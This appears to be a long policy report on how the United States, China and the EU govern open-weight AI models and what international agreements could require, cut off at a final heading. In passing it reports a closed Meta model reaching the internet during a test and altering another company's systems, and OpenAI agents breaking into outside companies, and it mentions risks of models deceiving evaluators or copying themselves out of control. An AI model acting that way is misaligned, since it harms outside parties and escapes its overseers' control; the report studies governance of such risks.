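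APEC statements aren't binding, and this one doesn't define "strong security assurance." The phrase could mean that a government tests every model before release, or that a developer publishes a page of reassuring results. Wei Sun of Counterpoint, a research firm, thinks it gives hesitant governments a way to accept open models while keeping the right to test and verify them. That reading would fit Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark two days earlier that Chinese models had to meet the same standards as American ones. An American official could also cite the statement's reference to intellectual property to oppose distillation, while a Chinese official could cite the rest of it to oppose a ban on Chinese models. Both countries could sign because neither had to settle those questions. Moonshot published K3's weights four days later.

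### A false start in Geneva

Only the United States and China can settle most of these issues, and their first attempt at formal talks on AI went badly. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to a history from Fudan University. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

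The mismatch arose partly because different kinds of agencies led the talks. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, with support from the science and technology ministries. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that China saw the talks, much like earlier ones on climate, as both a technical discussion and a way to steady the whole relationship. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led for the Americans, who treated AI as a national security issue.

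Biden and Xi agreed later in 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little else followed until Trump went to Beijing in May 2026.

### Beijing, May 2026: keeping models from non-state actors

The Chinese account of that visit was brief. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments and that both countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance. Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported.

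Bessent's remark applies to open weights, whether or not he meant it to, because non-state actors can get any model whose weights are published. The obvious example of a dangerous model that spring was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from public release so that hackers couldn't exploit it. Taken literally, Bessent's aim would require both governments to stop developers from publishing the weights of any model with Mythos's abilities. Based on the lags measured for cyber tasks, an open developer might be able to publish such a model within about half a year of Mythos's appearance, or somewhat later if that jump in ability proves hard to repeat.

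Neither government announced such a rule. Bessent may have been thinking only of theft, but a paper from the international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing raises the same worry he described. It warns that small groups, or even individuals, could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and argues that neither country would benefit.

The rest of the summit was also vague, perhaps by design. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compares the two governments' accounts and finds "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which both claimed to have secured stability but meant different things by it.

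Some American experts wanted to keep open models out of the talks. Two days before K3's launch, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommended a modest exchange of technical practices on issues such as cyber threats and weapons-related misuse. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua similarly suggested that holding separate meetings on chips would improve the atmosphere. This is sensible advice for getting talks started, given what happened in Geneva, but officials probably couldn't discuss misuse for long without discussing who can download the model. Leaving that question out would let them share methods for measuring the danger but prevent them from agreeing on what to do about it.

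### September: one agreement in two texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. On the last day, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published *Before the first AI crisis*, in which Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet with two AI items, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

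| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The most visible difference is the name used for AI. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and went on using "artificial intelligence". This probably doesn't matter much in practice, unless one side comes to think the channel is only for incidents involving some future, more powerful kind of system.

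Both texts have more serious omissions. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, although American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two countries' armed forces hold their own talks on a narrower subject. They met in Shanghai in November, under an existing maritime safety agreement, to discuss unsafe encounters. But progress on a new memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, according to *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026).

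Open weights make the missing definition harder to write. When someone misuses a closed model, its developer may notice and can tell its government, which can then warn the other government. When hackers run a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model, DeepSeek can't see what they do, and the victim or the victim's security company will often be the first to know. So the American government might well be warning Beijing about a Chinese model, and neither text obliges Beijing to act on the warning. Even if Beijing wanted to act, it couldn't withdraw the downloaded copies. The channel would be more useful for warnings before publication, of the kind Z.ai gave voluntarily in August. But governments couldn't require such warnings without agreeing on what a developer has to report.

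Neither leader seemed eager to go further at the time. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's public remarks instead emphasized that AI should always remain under human control, and he proposed that the two countries guard together against its misuse. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

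### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as well as practices for keeping human judgment in command. Of everything officials have said about the US-China talks, this comes closest to a policy on open weights, because it concerns tests before release. But exchanging practices doesn't commit either country to using them, so a developer in either one could still skip the tests, or run them and release the model whatever the results.

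After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This was the main result he announced, and it extends the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons. But the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, as VOA noted, so outsiders can't check what counts as a "major" action or as human involvement.

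Xinhua's account was again more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent described, but it doesn't commit China to anything as definite.

Trump's language had changed since September. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". If he meant it, he no longer wanted to leave AI exactly where it is. He didn't say what the regulations would be or whether they would apply to open models.

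In the same interview, Bessent described Chinese models as a threat. He said that any AI-based attack comes from them, which is too strong a claim, since OpenAI's own agents had broken into outside companies in July. He also said that the best defence was for American labs to stay ahead. The American government is therefore discussing with China how to test models before release while treating China's released models as a reason to go faster. The Chinese delegation had gone to Geneva to get the limits on China's access to advanced chips lifted, but the Commerce Department tightened them three days before the leaders met.

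In mid-November the Financial Times reported that the United States and eight partners had agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). This is international coordination on AI, but it concerns dependence on China, and protecting a supply chain doesn't make a model safer to publish. The agreement could affect open models indirectly if it made chips scarcer for Chinese developers.

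By early December, AI had not become a fixed item on the wider diplomatic agenda. In Shenzhen, right after meeting each other, Trump and Xi met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. The Korea Times lists UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts as subjects of the three leaders' joint statement, but not AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, for the fourth time in 2026. The United States, which had asked the G20 to leave AI alone, was hosting the group's summit in Miami that month and would have the most influence over its agenda.

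### Which rungs of the ladder are occupied

Of the five kinds of coordination, which range from warning channels up to prohibition, the United States and China have formally agreed only to the lowest. They have agreed to set up a warning channel but have not publicly agreed on its purpose. Shared evaluation methods exist in part, and the network of testing institutes is developing them without China. Bessent expects to exchange practices with Beijing, which might eventually connect the two efforts.

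Nobody has agreed to common pre-release tests or to limits on the pace of AI development. The Seoul commitments come closest to common tests, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own results, and most of the Chinese developers that now matter most for open weights were absent when the others signed. A government could try to base a common test on APEC's "strong security assurance", but it would have to persuade the twenty other members that this was what they had agreed to.

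The understandings on nuclear weapons and military decisions are prohibitions of a sort, and Trump and Xi reached the one on military decisions while still unable to define an incident. But both restrict how a state uses AI and leave developers free to build and publish what they like. A president can give orders to his own army whether or not a model's weights are public. To keep a dangerous open model from everyone else, he would have to give orders to a company before it published the model, and he would want to know that the other president was doing the same.

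## How do the United States, China and the European Union treat open models at home?

Developers do not need permission to publish a model's weights in the United States, China or the European Union. The EU comes closest to requiring it, because its AI Act makes developers of the largest models test them, whether or not the weights are public. The US federal government asks to test some closed models before release, but reportedly not open ones. China regulates companies that offer AI services to its public, and its rules may not cover developers that only publish weights.

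### The United States: support for open models, review for closed ones

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 backed open models for commercial and strategic reasons. Start-ups can build on them without depending on a closed developer, and organisations with sensitive data can run them on their own machines. The United States would also gain influence if companies and universities abroad adopted American open models as their standard. The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models. In November 2026 a White House official told Reuters that the policy was still "strong support", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. But the administration has not made open models an official national security priority. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted that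 they were absent from a White House list of 15 critical technologies.

The United States currently reviews new models under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Several agencies devise a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can prepare their defences. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order gives officials no authority to require a licence for developing or publishing a model.

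The order doesn't mention weights, so an open model could qualify under its wording. The exclusion came on 4 August, when officials described the review framework to AI companies in a closed meeting. The government hasn't published the framework, and accounts of it differ. According to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American media, reported that American open-weight models were exempt and that only closed American models with leading cyber capabilities would be reviewed. The accounts are compatible, because a review limited to closed American models would exclude open models from any country.

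Xinhua also reported that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. That would make the exclusion easier to defend, since K3 did far worse than the leading American models in the British and American cyber tests. But this defence would not last long if open models are only about half a year behind on cyber tasks.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the exclusion makes no sense and attributes it partly to an industry campaign. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt version 1.2 from the tests that version 1.1 would need.

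Opponents reply that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can strip out its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that users can remove a closed model's safeguards too. A more direct answer is that the objection applies only to tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The American benchmark is meant to measure what a model can do, which is more useful to know if its safeguards won't last.

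### Export controls and published weights

Closed developers have a further reason to cooperate with the voluntary review. A June order from the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export control powers of this kind. MacCarthy calls the review "voluntary in name only" because the government could use these powers against any company that refuses to take part.

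The threat of export controls is much weaker against open models, because American export regulations generally don't cover software or technology that its owner has made public. The Biden administration kept this exception for published weights in January 2025, when it issued controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each advance in open models would have reduced the number of closed models it controlled. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

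An American developer that publishes its weights therefore avoids both the federal review and most of the threat behind it. For safety, open models need review more than closed ones do, because the developer can't withdraw them if something goes wrong.

State law is stricter in some respects. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and has no exemption for open weights. Their developers must report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. But the law doesn't set a level of danger above which developers must keep the weights private.

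### Washington's measures against Chinese models

After K3's launch in July, some American officials talked about restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction companies it found guilty of stealing intellectual property this way. It had not done so by 18 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

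The government did order its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computers. The Secretary of Homeland Security signed the order on 24 July, and it became public on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. It also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models. It does not cover defence and intelligence procurement, and civilian agencies can apply for exceptions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*.

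The department's main reason is that DeepSeek stores users' data on servers in China. This is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app but a poor one to remove a copy of the model that an American company runs on American servers, because the data need never reach China. For those copies, the department has to rely on its other concern, reported in The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, that the models may contain malware or other security flaws. An agency could look for those flaws in any model, but the order applies only to DeepSeek. In September, Reuters reported that a US government website was using a model from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations.

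Two Republican committee chairmen in Congress have been investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models since April, when they wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). In November they urged the administration to bar government agencies and contractors from using these models and to give American open developers more computing resources. The administration was considering a milder rule requiring companies to say on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The rule would be meant to discourage a practice that is already very common. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese.

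All these measures depend on where the developer is based. None requires anyone to find out whether a model could help users attack a power grid, so they give other countries no safety standard to adopt.

### China: binding rules for services, guidance for frontier risks

China has benefited from open models. Webster notes that the attention they bring helps start-ups attract investors and staff, and that foreign users of Qwen may go on to buy Chinese cloud services. Cheap open models also undercut the prices of the American companies that benefit from chip controls.

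Openness weakens the chip controls. A company with few chips struggles to serve its customers and train its next model at the same time, but customers who download the weights can use their own chips or rent them from someone else. According to The News, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded that China's open ecosystem lets it innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power. Openness helps more with running models than with training them, because the developer still has to find the chips for training.

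Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet settled how to balance encouraging open source with controlling AI's risks, although some observers took Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech in Shanghai as a decision to keep Chinese models open. Xi encouraged open source in the first of his four points, but in the second he called for risk awareness and "controllability", and he ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. His phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed, so it was hardly a new decision about publishing weights. Beijing's existing rules also support Webster's conclusion.

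China's binding rules are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which apply when a company provides a service to the public in mainland China. According to Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, a provider may need a security assessment and an official filing before launch, and afterwards has duties such as labelling AI-generated content. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms behind the service. But releasing a model's weights alone may not clearly count as providing a service to the public.

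Chinese regulators probably see more of the leading open models than this gap suggests, because the models' developers usually run chatbots in China too. A Chinese company that downloads someone else's model and offers it to the public also takes on a provider's duties, but a host in another country does so only if it serves people in mainland China.

China deals with frontier risks separately, in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee wrote. The framework covers risks that also worry Western labs, such as models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, and no outside evaluator has a legal right to continuing access to a model while a Chinese company trains it.

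### Is Beijing about to limit releases?

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials didn't regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 as unacceptable risks. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, since people in China have to identify themselves to get online and the authorities watch the platforms where a movement might form. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to change them.

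Signs of a change appeared in July. The Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, so safety was not the ministry's only concern. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent. Nine days later Xi gave his speech, and Moonshot published K3's weights before the end of the month.

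In *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, published in his newsletter Transpacifica, Webster suggested two things to watch for. One was a lab keeping a new model closed after previously publishing its best. Alibaba had already done this by April, apparently for business reasons, so we can infer little about the government from its closed flagship of autumn 2026. The other was evidence that open models contained limits the government had required. The events of October look more like this second sign. Ding and Anderson reported that Chinese companies were scaling back cyber capabilities as the Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of tools for attacking critical infrastructure.

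The proposal could limit the publishing of weights if the ministry treats uploading them to a foreign website as an export. A developer would then have to test a model's cyber capabilities before uploading it to know whether the ban applied. China would in effect require pre-release testing through its export law, without changing its rules on AI services.

### The European Union: an exemption that ends at systemic risk

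The EU has an open-weight developer, Mistral, and many companies that build on models from elsewhere. The preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act describes open-source models as a source of research, innovation and economic growth. The Act therefore gives their developers an exemption, but only a narrow one.

Since August 2025, the European Union has required every provider of a new general-purpose model, including open-source developers, to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers other than open-source developers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model.

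To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and must also publish information about the model's architecture and use. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a licence does not qualify if it requires some commercial users to obtain a separate licence. K3's licence has such a clause, so it probably would not qualify.

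The exemption disappears for a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the amount is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and R1 needed comparatively little extra training. R1, which alarmed Washington in January 2025, would therefore have fallen below the threshold. Developers who follow the leaders need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed compute threshold is particularly likely to miss their models. The Commission can still designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or reach, but it first has to know about the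 model.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, including by attacking it to find flaws, and must reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer runs the tests, although the Commission can carry out its own evaluation. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to publish the model.

These duties also apply to foreign developers. A company counts as a provider if it places a model on the EU market, even for free, and under the Commission's guidelines this includes releasing a model for download from a public repository. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model, but that can't retrieve copies of weights that have already been published. A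 fine may also be hard to collect from a Chinese start-up with no assets in Europe. The Commission's first list of signatories to the voluntary code explaining how to comply included Mistral but no Chinese developers. Meta refused to sign.

A developer can also try to keep its model out of Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, withheld the main rights from companies and individuals based in the EU. If a European company builds such a model into a product anyway, the guidelines can make that company responsible as the model's provider.

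Fine-tuning falls largely outside these rules. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that. The threshold protects small companies from excessive paperwork, but it also means the person who makes a model more dangerous may have no duty to test it.

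### What could a common rule use?

The three systems differ on almost every point that a shared standard would have to settle.

| | United States (federal) | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Cyber capability on a classified benchmark | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Placing a general-purpose model on the market, with stricter duties for systemic risk |
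| Who tests | The government, if the developer agrees | The provider, subject to inspection | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses |
| Open weights | Reportedly left out | Publication alone may not count as a service | Partly exempt, but not if the risk is systemic |
| Binding force | Voluntary | Binding for services, guidance for frontier risks | Binding |

The three governments' approaches are closest on offensive cyber capabilities. The American review exists to measure them, China's draft export ban would restrict them, and the EU's voluntary code treats them as a systemic risk. A common rule could require all developers to test highly capable models for these capabilities before publishing the weights. The governments could adopt it without first agreeing on a compute threshold or a definition of open source.

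Loss of control is another possible subject for international coordination, because it appears in both China's framework and the EU's code. The American order covers only cyber capabilities, so the United States would have to widen its review to include it.

The National Security Agency is unlikely to share a classified benchmark of cyber weapons with Beijing, and the European Commission could hardly fine a company over a score the company isn't allowed to understand. The countries would need a separate test that all of them could run, even if the Americans kept a secret one for their own use.

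The United States would also have to stop exempting open models and make at least some testing compulsory. MacCarthy proposes doing both by requiring any model sold or offered in the United States, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with American safety rules. The EU already takes this approach. MacCarthy argues that the requirement would give Washington more to bargain with, since Chinese developers currently get access to the American market without any review. But National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours.

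China would have less to change in principle, because it already accepts checks before a service launches, but it would have to apply them to the publication of weights too. The export proposal might do this, but only for models that leave the country. The American order against Anthropic likewise targeted only foreigners. If both governments keep relying on export controls, each can stop its companies from releasing a dangerous model abroad while its own agencies keep using it, and each will have good reason to suspect the other of doing so.

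## What would stronger agreements ask of open-model developers?

The main designs for a stronger international agreement differ in what they would require before a developer's next release. The mildest would have the developer file an emergency plan, while the strictest would bar anyone from training another model as large as DeepSeek's V3. None includes a way to recall weights that a developer has already published. Most of the designs regulate training and have no rule on publishing weights, so they would affect open-model developers through provisions written for other purposes.

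### Emergency plans without a treaty

Leading AI companies have published safety policies that set out which test results would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens if prevention fails. A company knows which results would make it act, but not what its rivals, its cloud provider or the government would do after an incident, so they would all have to work that out during the crisis.

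Mengesha proposes a registry of emergency plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating how they would respond, what would trigger the response and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and point out gaps. It could reward good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and an organisation that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

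The registry would be useful even if many developers stayed out. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players who wanted to cooperate still stopped investing in a common defence when they didn't know where the danger point was. Mengesha thinks people hold back when they doubt that others will act, and a registry can reduce that doubt among participants. It could start within one country, between Britain and the United States, or among a few labs. Mengesha considers a single global scheme unrealistic while states distrust one another, and prefers small schemes with compatible procedures that can join up later.

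This argument supports sharing plans more than it supports expecting restraint, because a rival's plan may not be reassuring. Anthropic, for example, has said that a developer could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without them. If cheap open models kept triggering clauses like that, the registry would only give everyone advance notice that developers were widely lowering their safeguards.

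Mengesha doesn't discuss open weights, but emergency plans suit open models better than many stricter rules do, because responders don't need to control the model. Moonshot can't promise to withdraw K3, but the companies that host it could promise to stop serving it, and a power company could promise to isolate certain systems during an attack, whoever built the model.

### Certified countries and restricted trade

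In 2023 Robert Trager and others proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes how it would work. The organisation would set standards and check whether each government complied. To keep its certificate, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Firms would need a licence to train models using more than a certain amount of compute, and cloud companies could refuse to serve firms without one.

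The threat of losing trade is meant to enforce the standards. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and could be enforced. The scheme could begin with few members and no treaty, but exclusion would be a weak threat unless those members had large markets. Scholefield and colleagues think other states would have a powerful incentive to follow if the United States and China both adopted it.

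Certification would make governments answerable for their open-model developers. If the standards required tests before release, the Chinese government would have to make sure that Moonshot ran them or risk losing China's certificate.

The trade penalty works less well when a model's weights are free to download. A certified country could stop its companies from paying Moonshot for a licence or selling a service built on K3. Airbnb would have to replace Qwen in its customer service agent if China lost its certificate. These restrictions would hurt a Chinese developer that hopes to make money abroad. But a hacker who downloads the weights isn't trading with anyone, and neither is a developer that wants influence more than revenue. Amodei's objection to banning American businesses from using Chinese models applies here too, because most people likely to misuse a model are not legitimate businesses.

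### An agency modelled on the IAEA

Other proposals would create an international agency with inspectors, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading while letting its members use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The campaign group PauseAI and the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil have each proposed such an agency for AI.

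*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a full draft whose writers admit they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member state had a vote. A council of 15, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, could order an inspection of a suspicious site by majority vote, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Only member states could own large clusters of AI chips. As with the NPT, a country would accept inspection and keep the benefits of the technology.

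The comparison with nuclear weapons works fairly well for chips. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a handful of companies make them, and the data centres that house them use a lot of power. Inspectors can count chips much as they can account for uranium.

The comparison with enriched uranium fails for finished models because weights can be copied. A developer that publishes weights still has them, unlike a country that gives away uranium, and everyone who downloads them can make more copies. No inspector could establish how many copies exist or certify that a country had destroyed its last one.

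The NPT has also survived failures that an AI treaty might not. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Each case added one nuclear state. A single developer outside an AI treaty could publish a dangerous model and supply people in every country at once, including countries that had signed. The draft's commentary treats even one superintelligence built by a non-member as comparable to a mass nuclear exchange, so it accepts that the NPT's record wouldn't be good enough.

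Secret bomb designs, like models and unlike uranium, are information. The draft's commentary mentions a 1979 case in which the US government tried to stop a publication, *The Progressive*, from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot. However, someone who downloads a model has the finished product and needs only machines to run it on, while someone who reads a bomb design still has to find the material and build the bomb.

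Open models also weaken one incentive to join an agreement. The NPT offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that accept inspections, and Scholefield and colleagues think that sharing the benefits of AI is one of the more promising ways to attract members. But a government that can already download a model half a year behind the frontier has less reason to accept inspectors in exchange for a better one. It still needs chips to run the model, so offering chips would be a stronger incentive.

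An agency could still be useful if it stopped a dangerous model from being trained, because there would then be no file to copy. But it would have to succeed at that stage, since it would have little to inspect afterwards.

### A treaty triggered by compute or capability

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, which would let developers train powerful models if they pass audits. Government AI safety institutes would set a threshold for training compute and test models above it at intervals during development, with some access to the models' inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China.

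A treaty's threshold for training compute determines whether it covers leading open models. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10²¹ operations, the campaigner Tolga Bilge 10²³, Trager and others 10²⁴, and PauseAI 10²⁵. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so PauseAI's compute threshold would not have covered it by itself, but all the others would have. Bilge would reserve everything above 10²³ for a joint international laboratory, so DeepSeek could not lawfully have trained V3 on its own. Scholefield and colleagues reject special treatment for an international laboratory.

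The recommendations include security audits, so the lack of a rule on publishing weights is a serious omission. Many proposals require developers above the threshold to protect their weights from theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards and retrain the model for harmful purposes. Anyone who downloads published weights can do the same, so it makes no sense to require a company to guard weights it is about to publish. The security rule therefore either amounts to a ban on open release or needs an exception for open models, which would defeat the rule's purpose. Governments could reconcile security with open release by requiring developers to protect weights until an institute clears them for publication, but they would have to write that into the treaty.

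Stronger agreements would also have to specify who bears the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, wants tests to convince policymakers that a model is dangerous before they intervene. Miotti and Wasil think the developer should have to show that it is safe. Developers can't take back a model once they release it openly, which favours putting the burden on them. But Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current tests can't certify a system as safe, so applying Miotti and Wasil's rule strictly might prevent developers from publishing any powerful model.

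Some proposals use capabilities as a trigger alongside compute. PauseAI includes models that it expects to exceed GPT-4, but concedes that capabilities are hard to predict. This is a real problem when deciding which training runs to allow, but it matters much less when deciding which weights a developer may publish, because by then the model exists and an institute can test it. A treaty could use compute to decide which developers to inspect and capability to decide what they may release.

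Chinese models raise a practical difficulty because an institute may get the necessary access and security clearances only for models developed in its own country. The parties would therefore have to accept one another's results. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no single official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

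The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think AI substantially smarter than humans at everything could cause human extinction, and they want to halt progress towards it until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The proposal's limits match those in the book's draft treaty, but the United States and China would initially run the agreement alone, and either could veto a decision.

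The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval.

To enforce these limits, governments would find every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a monitored facility within 120 days. The owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer who stayed below the chip limit to avoid monitoring could do little that the agreement forbids.

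A cap on compute doesn't hold back capabilities for long if training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. At that rate, a developer could match it within the limit after:

years = ln 4 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.3

That is about 15 months, or four months at the sixtyfold annual rate suggested on LessWrong. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, more efficient chips, and ways to train models on scattered or consumer hardware. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version also forbids countries from publishing or teaching the banned research. This would seriously affect open-model developers, who depend on published methods and often publish their own. DeepSeek's more efficient attention mechanism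 is the sort of improvement the agreement is meant to stop.

### What would happen to the models people already have?
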